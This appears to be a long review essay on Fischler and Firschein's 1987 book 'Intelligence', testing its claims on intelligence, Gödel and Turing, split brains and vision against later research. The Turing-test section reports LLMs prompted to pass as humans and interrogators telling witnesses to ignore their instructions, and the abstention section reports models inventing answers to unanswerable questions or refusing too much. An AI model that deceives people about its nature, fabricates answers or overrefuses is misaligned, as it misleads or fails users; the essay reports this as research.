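# "Intelligence: The Eye, the Brain, and the Computer" (1987) by Martin Fischler and Oscar Firschein

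## The book and its account of intelligence

*Intelligence: The Eye, the Brain, and the Computer* (1987) is a book about human and machine intelligence by Martin Fischler and Oscar Firschein, two researchers at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. Both worked on machine vision, the attempt to make computers interpret images, with support from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They wrote for what they call the "Scientific American level reader", an educated person without training in the field, but also hoped to tell their colleagues something important.

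The book has three parts. The first, on foundations, covers intelligence in general, the brain and the computer, and representation, the form in which knowledge is encoded. The second, on cognition, covers reasoning, learning, language and expert systems (programs that reproduce a specialist's skill in one field). The third covers vision, first in animals and then in machines. Addison-Wesley published the book, and Fisher (2007) put a full scan online with the publisher's permission in *Fischler and Firschein's "Intelligence"*.

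### A list in place of a definition

In their opening chapter, *Intelligence*, Fischler and Firschein decline to define the term. They write that it has a dictionary meaning but no agreed scientific one, and that nobody has discovered quantitative laws about it. They expect the concept to change as people learn more about human thinking. They therefore offer the whole book as their answer, with a working list of eleven things one expects of an intelligent agent. Such an agent has beliefs, desires and intentions. It learns, solves problems by breaking them into parts, makes sense of ambiguous information, and plans by comparing the consequences of possible actions. It knows the limits of its own knowledge and abilities. It can tell similar situations apart, find what different ones have in common, and produce new ideas and analogies. It also perceives and models the world and uses language.

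The book lists consciousness, emotion, appreciation of art, sharp senses and motor skill separately, as related to intelligence but distinct from it. A machine could therefore count as intelligent without feeling anything. The main list doesn't weight its items or set a threshold for intelligence, so it is hard to use for deciding whether a machine is intelligent but rather good for describing in which respects it is. Fischler and Firschein find examples of impressive animal performance under every heading, and suspect that humans differ from the higher mammals mainly in degree.

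Fischler and Firschein then sort theories of intelligence into four kinds. Performance theories address how to test for intelligence and how scores on different tests correlate. Structural/function theories address the mechanisms that produce intelligence. Contextual theories address how intelligent behavior relates to the environment an organism has to cope with. Existence theories address the conditions required for intelligence to be possible.

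Most psychological theories of intelligence are performance theories, which Fischler and Firschein think offer very little insight. Their survey of the field shows why. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman used factor analysis, a statistical search for a few hidden factors behind many test scores, to argue that one general ability is used in every intellectual task. L. L. Thurstone used a more advanced form of the technique to argue that this general ability might be an artifact of several primary ones, such as memory and word fluency. J. P. Guilford proposed 120 separate abilities (five mental operations, times four kinds of content, times six kinds of product) and no general one. If the same family of methods can yield one factor, several or 120, it is unlikely to establish how the mind works. Fischler and Firschein expect to learn more by asking what computations intelligent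 behavior requires, so most of the book is about structural/function theories.

Fischler and Firschein mention two schools of thought on where intelligence can exist. One regards it as a nonphysical property of living things, and the other expects it to emerge from organic matter but never from silicon. They themselves start from the assumption that intelligence is a property of formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which statements follow mechanically, and that the physical material makes no difference. They note that most AI researchers agree, and they quote Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, as saying that symbols can be made of almost anything. They recognize that any proven limit on formal systems is therefore either a limit on intelligence or a reason to doubt the assumption.

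### A program that matches coins

Fischler and Firschein describe a small program that plays a coin-matching game to show how hard it is to recognize intelligence from the outside. On each turn the computer picks heads or tails, and the human player picks too before seeing the computer's choice. The human gains a point if the picks match and loses one if they don't. The human wins if their score reaches +25, and the computer wins if it reaches −25. The player may not flip a coin or use any other random device.

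The program keeps a table with 16 rows, one for each possible sequence of four moves by the player. In each row it counts how often the player followed that sequence with heads and how often with tails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the player's last four moves were HHTH and that this row holds 3 heads and 9 tails. The program predicts tails and, since it wins when the picks differ, plays heads. If the player does choose tails, the score drops by one and the tails count in that row rises to 10. The last four moves are now HTHT, so the program uses that row for its next prediction. If the counts there are 6 and 5, the prediction is hardly better than a guess.

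A player who keeps to the habit in the first row will lose there three times out of four. Over all 16 rows the program's edge will be smaller, but a small edge is enough. If the program wins 60 percent of plays, it gains a fifth of a point per play on average, and the score reaches −25 after about 125 plays. This fits Fischler and Firschein's report that the score stays near zero at first and the program then beats almost everyone, because people cannot act randomly even when they try. The program occasionally makes a less promising move to keep the player from working out how it operates.

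Fischler and Firschein describe the program as learning, because it adjusts its play to its opponent, and as understanding, because it knows the rules and predicts what the opponent will do. But the program only counts, and the programmer supplied the one real idea, that a person's last four moves help to predict the next. Fischler and Firschein conclude that performance on a single task is a poor guide to intelligence.

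Fischler and Firschein also note a possible reply, that people may work this way too. Most of the basic models people need could be inborn, and they may only select the right one and adjust its parameters. Fischler and Firschein don't rebut this reply, and it is a good one. Brains also have mechanisms, so if finding a mechanism were enough to rule out intelligence, a complete neuroscience would show that nobody is intelligent. The remaining objection to the 16-row table is its narrow range. It is no use in chess or conversation, and it fails even at matching coins once the opponent is allowed to flip a coin. Success at a task is stronger evidence of intelligence when the builder was less able to foresee that task.

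### IQ tests and the Turing test

Fischler and Firschein have the same reservation about IQ tests. They accept that such tests may predict how someone will do at school or in skilled work, which has to be checked empirically in each case. But test makers choose questions to give the results they expect. They drop questions on which boys or girls do systematically better. For the 1960 revision of the Binet test, they chose and scored the questions so that white Americans would average 100, with a standard deviation of 16. Alfred Binet himself insisted that his scores did not measure intelligence and served only to find children who needed help.

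Giving the test to a machine would be no better. Computers of the 1980s could already solve high school algebra problems, complete geometric analogies and answer questions about a simple story. This did not satisfy Fischler and Firschein, because someone had to prepare the machine specially for each task and nobody could explain a new one to it in ordinary conversation.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, had proposed conversation as a test of intelligence in 1950. In his "imitation game," an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. A machine then takes the man's place, and it counts as intelligent if the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Most later versions drop the man and the woman, and the machine tries to pass for a person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*,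 add that the well-known figures of five minutes and 70 percent come from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from his criterion.

Fischler and Firschein consider the Turing test more important historically and philosophically than practically. They accept that a machine that fails it may still be intelligent, but hold that success in "a free and unbounded conversation" with a discerning person is better evidence of intelligence than anything else one can measure. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) supports their view of the test's importance, on the grounds that Turing meant it as a thought experiment and that AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never contemplated running it.

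Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a three-party Turing test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with one human and one machine for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. Some of the language models received background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to act like a young, introverted person who was familiar with internet culture and fond of slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators were paying attention. In a second experiment, 205 people played 396 games of fifteen minutes, with GPT-5 replacing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took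 the machine for the human; guessing would produce 50 percent.

| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Fischler and Firschein's 1987 complaint about special preparation no longer holds in its original form. The experimenters prepared GPT-4.5 by describing the task to it in English, which the book said could not be done. But preparation still mattered a great deal, as the drop from 73 to 36 percent shows. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but are perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

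It is less clear whether the models met the book's own standard. The interrogators were laypeople, and their five-minute conversations had a median of eight messages. Those who did best typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Few thought of this, and Jones and Bergen cannot say whether the tricks worked or whether skilled interrogators happened to use them. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, which counts against the book's high ranking of conversation. Fischler and Firschein assumed that a machine would need to reason over an enormous store of knowledge about the world to sustain a conversation, but most interrogators never made the models do so.

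People who know the person being imitated can make more discerning interrogators. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitates one of them, using ten years of personal messages, and had 20 of that author's friends and colleagues judge it. The players discuss a set topic so that interrogators can't identify the author by asking about shared memories. Interrogators preferred the system to a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance.

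### Benjamin Franklin's telephone number

Ignorance was one of the better clues in Jones and Bergen's games, where interrogators who chose a witness because the witness did not know something tended to be right. The authors include knowing the limits of one's knowledge in their list of attributes and return to it in the second chapter, *The Brain and the Computer*. People asked for Benjamin Franklin's telephone number conclude at once that they don't know one, without running through all the numbers they remember. The authors write that this ability has no counterpart in computer memory systems.

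A 1987 database could also show that it had no entry for Franklin, but only after a search. The example is also a little unfair because it mixes two abilities. Anyone who recalls that Franklin died long before the telephone was invented can reject the question without searching their memory for numbers. That reasoning doesn't work for a cousin's old number, where only a sense of what one's memory contains will help.

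Researchers now test language models for both abilities under the name of abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts both saying "I don't know" and pointing out what is wrong with the question as abstention. Its main finding, surprisingly, is that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. *PhantomBench* (2026), which studies how models handle things that do not exist, summarizes earlier work as showing that models trained to be helpful tend to answer even unanswerable questions, and that larger models and other model families have the same fault.

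The models may still have some information about what they do not know. According to *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), Kadavath and colleagues explored in 2022 whether a model can learn to predict when it knows an answer. The 2025 paper offers a way to locate the boundary of a model's knowledge without further training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) measured how confident models were in replying "I don't know" at points in their reasoning where they could stop. Confidence in this reply was lower on questions where the model went on to invent an answer than on those where it properly abstained. Even so, the models often showed signs of recognizing that a question had no answer and answered it anyway. Training models to abstain can leave them refusing too much or still making things up, as *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes.

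So "no counterpart" is now too strong, because these models have something like the human sense of not knowing. But it guides their answers much less reliably than a person's sense does when they hear the question about Franklin. All of this research predates the models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

### Two paradigms and two hemispheres

To explain how intelligence works, Fischler and Firschein distinguish two general strategies. The first is the sequential paradigm, which solves a problem in steps, using a small part of the data at a time. The second is the gestalt paradigm, which processes all the data at once, as in recognizing a word or a face.

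Fischler and Firschein illustrate the difference with a peephole. Someone writes a word in an unusual typeface and covers it with an opaque card that has a small window in it. The subject may slide the card freely, and so can see every part of the word but never the whole word at once. They say the subject will not be able to read it. The peephole would do no harm if the problem could be split into nearly independent pieces, but reading an unfamiliar typeface can't be split that way.

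Fischler and Firschein claim that each half of the brain specializes in one paradigm: the left hemisphere in sequential work such as language, logic and planning, and the right in spatial and gestalt work. Some of their evidence comes from split-brain patients. To control these patients' severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that joins the hemispheres. In one test, an experimenter flashes the word "nut" on the left half of a screen, so that only the right hemisphere receives it. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picks out a nut by touch from a pile of hidden objects. But the patient cannot say what the word was, because speech depends mainly on the left hemisphere. Fischler and Firschein acknowledge some controversy about the exact specialization of the hemispheres, but they see little room for argument that these patients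 have two distinct streams of consciousness.

The second claim has fared worse. In *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers from several sides of the debate, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) agree that perception in these patients is largely split. Most cannot say whether two shapes, one on each side of the point they are looking at, are the same. But they can report, in words or with either hand, that a light flashed and where, anywhere in the visual field. A patient who says "nothing" after a word appears on the left may therefore mean that something appeared that he or she could not name. Patients' responses, unlike their perception, seem largely unified. The reviewers conclude that the evidence cannot yet show whether consciousness is split. *Visual integration across fixation* argues that it stays whole, because a patient who no longer combined the two half-images automatically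 could still do so deliberately. That evidence comes from a single patient, and two agents that have learned to cooperate could also produce the deliberate success.

The basic effect of the operation is well established. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients after a complete cut, and all three showed the same pattern of disconnection found in earlier studies. A fourth patient had kept about one centimeter at the rear of the corpus callosum, where fibers for vision are thought to run. The researchers expected this patient to combine only visual information across the hemispheres, but the patient passed every test, including those of touch and language. The tests took place almost six years or more after surgery, so the brain may have had time to reorganize. Michael Gazzaniga, whose early split-brain work is a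 main source for Fischler and Firschein, co-wrote the paper.

The nearest modern research on this specialization uses large letters made up of small ones, and compares how people process the whole and the parts. *Investigating the effects of continuous theta-burst stimulation over the posterior parietal cortex* summarizes evidence from brain injuries and brain imaging that the right hemisphere dominates for wholes and the left for parts, which broadly fits the book's account. Hausinger, Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *Spatio-Temporal Decoding of the Navon Task Challenges Rigid Hemispheric Asymmetries*, recorded magnetic signals from 63 people's brains during such a task. Information about the large letter appeared earlier than information about the small ones, but which hemisphere carried more of it varied widely from person to person. Chen, Cox and Aimola Davies (2024), in *Hemispheric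 asymmetry for global-local processing*, describe a further dispute over whether the asymmetry depends on the material being verbal or visual. Together, these papers suggest a tendency across groups that does not reliably hold for individuals. Even a firm result would support only part of the book's claim, because attending to small letters is not the same as reasoning in steps.

Fischler and Firschein finally use the distinction to explain why computers of the 1980s were so bad at seeing. They argue that a conventional digital computer is effective only for the sequential paradigm because it manipulates symbols one step at a time. This claim does not depend on the hemispheres, and the peephole example does not establish it. The subject with the card fails because people cannot hold enough fragments in mind to assemble the word. A computer that scans a page point by point can store every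 point and then compute over all of them. Fischler and Firschein also report Turing's proof that one universal machine can simulate any other, which means that a step-by-step computer can imitate a parallel one if it has enough time and memory. They had observed that the machines were slow and that nobody had found the right programs. Neural networks running on digital chips have since learned to recognize both words and faces.

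## Representation and the limits of computation

Whether a machine can solve a problem depends partly on how someone encodes the problem for it. This is a major theme of *Intelligence*, and Fischler and Firschein illustrate it with a puzzle. Seventeen sticks form a grid of six squares, in two rows of three. The task is to find every way to remove five sticks so that three squares remain with no stick left over.

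Searching by sticks means trying all 6,188 sets of five. It takes only 20 trials to pick three of the six squares to keep and check that exactly five sticks are left to remove. Arithmetic narrows the search further. Twelve sticks will remain, and three separate squares have twelve sides, so no two of the squares can share a side. They must alternate like the squares of one color on a chessboard, which leaves two arrangements, both of them solutions.

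Fischler and Firschein say the better representation reduces the number of trials by a factor of about 3,000, but they don't count the effort of finding it. That effort would hardly be worthwhile for a puzzle this small, since a computer can run 6,188 trials almost instantly. On a ten-by-ten grid, with 20 of the 220 sticks to remove and 50 squares to keep, there are more than 10²⁸ sets of sticks to try, but the argument about shared sides still leaves only two arrangements.

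### What no program can do

In *The Brain and the Computer*, Fischler and Firschein ask whether there are problems that a logical machine cannot solve, however they are encoded. They begin with the hope of early twentieth-century mathematicians for a formal system that would yield every mathematical truth and no falsehood. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no such system is possible.

Gödel coded statements as numbers. For example, one can code the sequence 2, 1, 1 as 2² × 3¹ × 5¹ = 60 and recover it by factoring 60. With such a code, a statement about numbers can also be a statement about proofs. Gödel used this to construct a statement S that amounts to "this statement is not provable" within a given formal system. If the system proves S, it has proved a false statement. Otherwise, S is true but the system cannot prove it.

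Fischler and Firschein say that Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system, which is too broad. It applies only to consistent systems that contain enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. For example, a system for whole numbers with addition but no multiplication can be complete.

Turing found a similar limit for computers. His idealized computer, the Turing machine, has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. For each combination of internal state and symbol, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Turing's thesis was that such a machine can carry out any procedure that someone can spell out exactly. Nobody can prove the thesis, because it defines an intuitive idea, but all other reasonable definitions of that idea have turned out to be equivalent.

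The book explains Turing's limit through a conversation. John says he has written a program, TESTER, that can determine whether any other program will halt. It takes a program's number N and an input D, and returns 1 if program N would halt on D and 0 if it would run forever. Mary then writes TRYOUT, which takes a number X and runs TESTER on the pair (X, X). If TESTER returns 1, TRYOUT loops forever. If TESTER returns 0, TRYOUT returns X and halts.

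TRYOUT is itself a program, so it has a number, which John works out to be 4,396. Suppose Mary runs TRYOUT on the input 4,396. If TESTER returns 1, meaning that TRYOUT will halt on this input, TRYOUT loops. If TESTER returns 0, meaning that TRYOUT will loop, TRYOUT halts. TESTER is wrong either way, so no program can do what John says TESTER does.

A version of Gödel's result follows from this one. Suppose a formal system proved only truths and could settle, for every program and input, whether the program halts. A computer could then act as a TESTER by listing the system's proofs until it reached the one it needed. Since no TESTER can be right about all programs, any formal system that proves only truths must miss some truth about halting. The argument still allows a TESTER that is right about most programs and returns "unknown" for the rest.

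### Problems that take too long

Some problems have solutions that take too long to find. Fischler and Firschein call a problem intractable if its solution time grows at least exponentially with its size. They contrast intractable problems with those solvable in polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the size.

A large class of problems known as NP-complete lies between the two. One is the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about two years to try them all. With 25 cities it would need about ten million years. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and such a method for one would yield one for every other. Adding up the distances is enough to check that a proposed route is shorter than 1,000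 kilometers, but checking that no shorter route exists is much harder.

In late November 2026, researchers still did not know whether polynomial-time methods exist for these problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that prediction markets put the chance of an answer before 2028 at more than 50 percent, up from 5 percent a week earlier. He calls the jump an overreaction.

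Fischler and Firschein note that, for digital computers, no reasonable change of encoding makes an intractable problem tractable. This limits the lesson of the stick puzzle, because a better representation can save enormous effort without changing how fast the work grows with problem size in the hardest cases. But most cases people care about are not the hardest. For example, specialized programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities by ruling out most routes without trying them.

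### Does Gödel's theorem apply to people?

Fischler and Firschein set out three views of what Gödel's theorem means for minds, and do not choose between them.

Following rules is different from proving theorems, and Gödel's theorem limits only what a formal system can prove. The coin-matching program follows its rules exactly, and its predictions are still often wrong. A brain could be just as mechanical and still assert falsehoods, contradict itself and change its mind. The theorem therefore does not show that there are truths neither people nor machines can know, even though some argue this on the grounds that both are hardware obeying mechanical laws and a person's neural structure is a formal system. S need not stay unknown forever either, because a system with an extra axiom can prove it, although the larger system will have an unprovable statement of its own.

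Another view is that the theorem limits only machines, because people can introspect and interpret their experience. The philosopher J. R. Lucas gave the best-known argument for this in 1961, claiming that a person can see that S is true while the machine cannot prove it. But S is sure to be true only if the system is consistent, so the person must first know that it is. A person could plausibly know this about a simple system of arithmetic, but nobody could simply see it for a system complicated enough to describe a human mathematician. Without independent knowledge of the system's consistency, the person knows only that S is true if the system is consistent, which the system itself can prove.

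The last view is that the theorem matters little for either, because most knowledge of the world comes from induction in inconsistent systems. This is the most convincing of the three, but in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so people must have some way to stop their contradictions from spreading. Induction also doesn't avoid the halting problem, since a program that learns from examples is still a program.

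### Spaghetti, string and soap film

Fischler and Firschein thought that physical devices might at least escape some of the limits on speed. A program that sorts n numbers by comparing them in pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons. The "spaghetti computer," which they take from A. K. Dewdney's column in *Scientific American*, seems to do better. The user cuts a piece of spaghetti to a length proportional to each number, holds the pieces loosely and brings the bundle down on a table, then takes out the tallest piece, the next tallest, and so on. The total time is proportional to n.

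A digital computer can also sort numbers of limited length in time proportional to n, by dropping them into bins one digit at a time instead of comparing them. The spaghetti method has a less obvious drawback as well, which is the length of the pieces. If neighboring whole numbers are to differ by a tenth of a millimeter, the largest 20-digit number needs a piece about one light-year long, while the computer needs only 20 digits to represent it.

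The "string computer" finds the shortest path between two points in a network. Rings represent the points, and strings of the right lengths connect them. When two of the rings are pulled apart, the taut strings mark the shortest path between them. Fischler and Firschein say this beats a bound of order n² for n points. But if every point is connected to every other, building the device requires cutting n(n − 1)/2 strings, which is already of order n².

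The soap-film device is the most interesting because it addresses an NP-complete problem. The Steiner tree problem is to connect a set of points by the shortest possible network, with extra junctions allowed. Pins between two sheets of plastic represent the points, and when the device is dipped in soap solution, the film forms a network between the pins. Fischler and Firschein call the result only "potentially optimal" and say that no analog device is known to completely solve an intrinsically difficult problem. The film comes to rest when no small change would shorten it, but a quite different network may be shorter still, so the method quickly produces a network without verifying that it is the shortest.

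Quantum computers are more serious candidates today. They could factor large numbers far faster than conventional computers can with any known method, but nobody has found a quantum method that solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time. A quantum computer needs about √N steps to search blindly through N possibilities, so if N grows exponentially with the size of the problem, the number of steps does too.

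### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Physical devices also fail. Fischler and Firschein report that the human brain loses more than 1,000 neurons every day without replacing them, while the loss of one component would usually stop a computer of their time. They describe a remedy that the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1950s, which is to build N copies of every part, feed each input to all of them, and accept a result if a large enough share of the copies agree.

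Making a machine reliable through redundancy can take many extra components. In the book's example, a machine has 2,500 elements that each act every five microseconds and fail once in 200 operations. Without redundancy, 12 or 13 elements would fail at each step. To run for eight hours without error, the machine would need 20,000 copies of each element, or 50 million elements in all.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had found a more efficient method for messages in 1948. If a sender transmits four bits three times, the receiver can correct one error by majority vote, but this takes 12 bits. Shannon's method takes seven. The sender adds three parity bits, each chosen to make the number of 1s even in a particular group of four bits. The groups overlap so that each of the seven bits belongs to a different combination of them. If noise flips one bit, the receiver can identify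 it by checking which groups now have an odd number of 1s. Here again, a better representation replaces brute-force repetition. Fischler and Firschein doubt that either method explains how the brain keeps working, because both only slow the effects of decay without repairing anything.

### A guesser and a checker

At the end of the chapter, Fischler and Firschein ask how people seem to overcome the limits on logical machines. They suggest that an "illogical" system could guess answers by induction and analogy and pass them to a logically correct checker. If enough of the guesses are good, the combined system may succeed where a consistent mechanical system would fail. The idea relies on answers often being easier to check than to find. They add that a correct guess settles a question, but failing to find an answer almost never shows that none exists.

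Fischler and Firschein give the example of a Turing machine that has to report whether the number of 1s in a row on its tape is odd or even. If the machine can report this by where it stops, two states are enough, because it can switch between them at each 1. The problem becomes much harder if the machine has to print its answer to the left of the row, as a single 1 for odd and two for even. A machine with six states is easy to find, and one with four takes cleverness. In 1987 nobody knew whether three states were enough.

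A three-state Turing machine has six rules with 16 options each, so there are 16⁶ such machines, or over 16 million. Fischler and Firschein argue that trying them all might not show whether one solves the problem, because one would have to know whether each machine halts with the right answer on every input, and halting is undecidable in general. They conclude that people easily find an answer here by intuition, though nobody has devised a mechanical procedure for finding one.

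But the machine that people find by intuition has four or six states, and they knew no better than computers whether three were enough. The appeal to undecidability is also weak. To reject a machine, one needs only a single row of 1s on which it fails. If it halts with the wrong answer, running it reveals the failure. A proof is needed only if it never halts, and the proof may be simple for a machine this small.

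The busy beaver problem, in the same chapter, is a counterexample. It asks for the largest number of 1s that a machine with n states can write on a blank tape before halting. Fischler and Firschein give the answers for one, two and three states as 1, 4 and 6. Proving the last answer required showing that none of the 16 million three-state machines writes more than six 1s and then halts. No program can compute the answer for every n, because the answers eventually outgrow every function that a program can compute. This doesn't rule out finding the answer for a particular n.

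For five states, where there are about 63 trillion machines, the book gives only a lower bound of 17. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that the answer is 4,098. Its members wrote programs to recognize common patterns in machines that run forever, and wrote separate proofs for the few machines that fit none of these patterns. They then checked the entire argument with Coq, a program that verifies proofs.

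### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI systems that write mathematical proofs are a better example of the guesser and the checker. Many of them use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean's timeline for January 2026 lists AxiomProver, a system that solved 8 of 12 problems in the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

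On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and sets the tightest possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value.

Analogy was central to finding the proof. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes starting from a toy setting that combined two different ideas, then guiding the work toward an analogous situation for the real problem. The argument descends from Stepanov's proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis for function fields. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity (roughly, how many times a function is zero at the same point), which is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude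 suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

The proof was checked as strictly as Fischler and Firschein could have wished. Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had explained which tests AI-written Lean code needs. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed all four: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, it proves that statement, and the proof is valid. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library (Loeffler and Stoll, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025), so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel, which checks whether each step is valid.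 A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. Neither kernel found an error.

The likeness to the book's proposal has limits. Fischler and Firschein imagined an "illogical" guesser that supplies an answer and a checker that tests it. Mathematicians had guessed long ago that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but no device could test that guess directly. Alpöge and Claude had to supply the whole chain of reasoning, some 17 million lines of it, so the guesser's side did most of the logical work.

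The proof also doesn't get around the limits that Gödel and Turing proved. Claude is a program, so Claude and Lean together are still a mechanical system. According to Rubinstein, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A program that listed every possible Lean proof in order of length would therefore have reached it eventually, though not in any useful time. Good guesses shorten an otherwise hopeless search, but they cannot make an unprovable statement provable.

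A checker can also approve a correct proof of the wrong theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Xena's finding that in around 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

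Checkers can have faults too, and Xena mentions that Lean once had a bug that undermined its soundness. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used several checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. That guarantee holds only relative to set theory. It needs some such assumption because, as Gödel showed, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

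Fischler and Firschein did not consider that a checker might accept an argument that nobody understands. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks do not explain the proof, and that Alpöge released only the code because written versions were more than 250,000 pages. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that also passed every check. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft is 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove.

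## Vision as a form of reasoning

In the preface to *Intelligence*, Fischler and Firschein write that perception requires a reasoning ability "at least equal to that needed for the most difficult problem-solving tasks." The claim sounds odd because people see without effort. Fischler and Firschein answer that the eyes give the brain two flat, distorted images rather than a copy of the world, and the brain has to work out what could have produced them.

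### Eyes, brains and illusions

Fischler and Firschein draw some of their support from evolution. In *Perception (Vision)*, the third part of the book, they describe the first eyes as light-sensitive cells on the surface of the body. Cells at the bottom of a pit worked better because the pit protected them and let them detect the direction of light more precisely. A pit with a narrow opening also projects an image, as a pinhole camera does. Fischler and Firschein suggest that these images gave animals a reason to evolve nervous systems that could interpret them. Seeing distant things is useful only to an animal that can plan.

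This makes it plausible that vision and intelligence evolved together, but not that seeing is a kind of reasoning. The book's own example of the female *Pepsis* wasp suggests that excellent perception of one kind doesn't need general intelligence. The wasp finds a tarantula in its burrow, forces it onto its back and stings it in a soft membrane between the joints. Fischler and Firschein think this takes perception equal to almost anything human vision can do, yet the wasp is poor at most other visual tasks.

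Physiology suggests that human vision relies more on the brain than a frog's does. One of the four kinds of detector in a frog's eye responds to small, dark, roughly round objects that move. This detector helps the frog catch flies, but the frog ignores dead ones. In people, damage to an area of the brain next to the main visual area can leave patients able to describe an object's parts and draw its outline accurately, but unable to recognize it.

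Illusions are the book's best evidence that vision is a form of reasoning. Four black disks, each with a quarter missing, can make people see a white square lying on top of them, with edges that continue across blank paper. Fischler and Firschein explain that the visual system infers a covering object from the gaps and then adjusts the perceived brightness to fit. Another example is the "impossible" triangle, whose three bars seem to join in a way that no solid object could. A real object can look like this from exactly the right place, where two ends that are far apart line up. The visual system assumes that a small step sideways would not change the picture, so it takes the ends to be joined.

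In both cases, people see something that the image alone does not determine, so seeing must involve some kind of inference. But the triangle looks just as impossible to someone who knows the trick, whereas a good reasoner would drop a premise after learning that it was false. The illusions therefore support a weaker claim than the one in the preface, namely that seeing depends on automatic inferences, which may have little in common with solving a hard problem.

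### From a photograph to a description

In *Computational Vision*, Fischler and Firschein explain how programs of the 1980s tried to do the same job. The dominant approach, called signals-to-symbols, turned raw image data, stage by stage, into a symbolic description of the scene. Given a photograph of a white cottage beside a road, with a tree in front of one corner, a typical system would first divide it into a grid of 256 by 256 points and record the brightness of each on a scale of 256 levels, giving 65,536 numbers.

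The low-level stage begins by smoothing out noise. If five neighboring points on the cottage wall have brightness values of 200, 200, 80, 200 and 200, the 80 is probably noise. Replacing it with the average of the five gives 176, while the median gives 200. The median also preserves edges better.

Next the program looks for edges. A common method, the Sobel operator, takes a three-by-three block of points and subtracts the left column from the right one, counting the middle row twice. Where the wall meets a dark hedge with a brightness of 40, the difference is 160 and the result, ignoring its sign, is 640. Where it meets a pale sky with a brightness of 210, the result is only 40. Slanting sunlight can also produce a result of 40 on the wall itself, by making each point 5 levels brighter than the one before, so no threshold can separate this shading from the edge against the sky.

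Fischler and Firschein describe a way to remove gradual shading from an image, called lateral inhibition, which animals' eyes also use. A program compares the average brightness of a small window with that of a larger window around the same point. The two averages are equal where brightness changes at a steady rate, so the shading disappears, but they differ near a sudden change in brightness.

The low-level stage produces arrays that record features such as edges, color, texture and the estimated tilt of surfaces. It must rely on the assumptions that neighboring points usually belong to the same surface and that the camera was not in a special position where separate things happen to line up. The impossible triangle depends on the second assumption. If the cottage roof lines up exactly with a distant hill, the program may join them.

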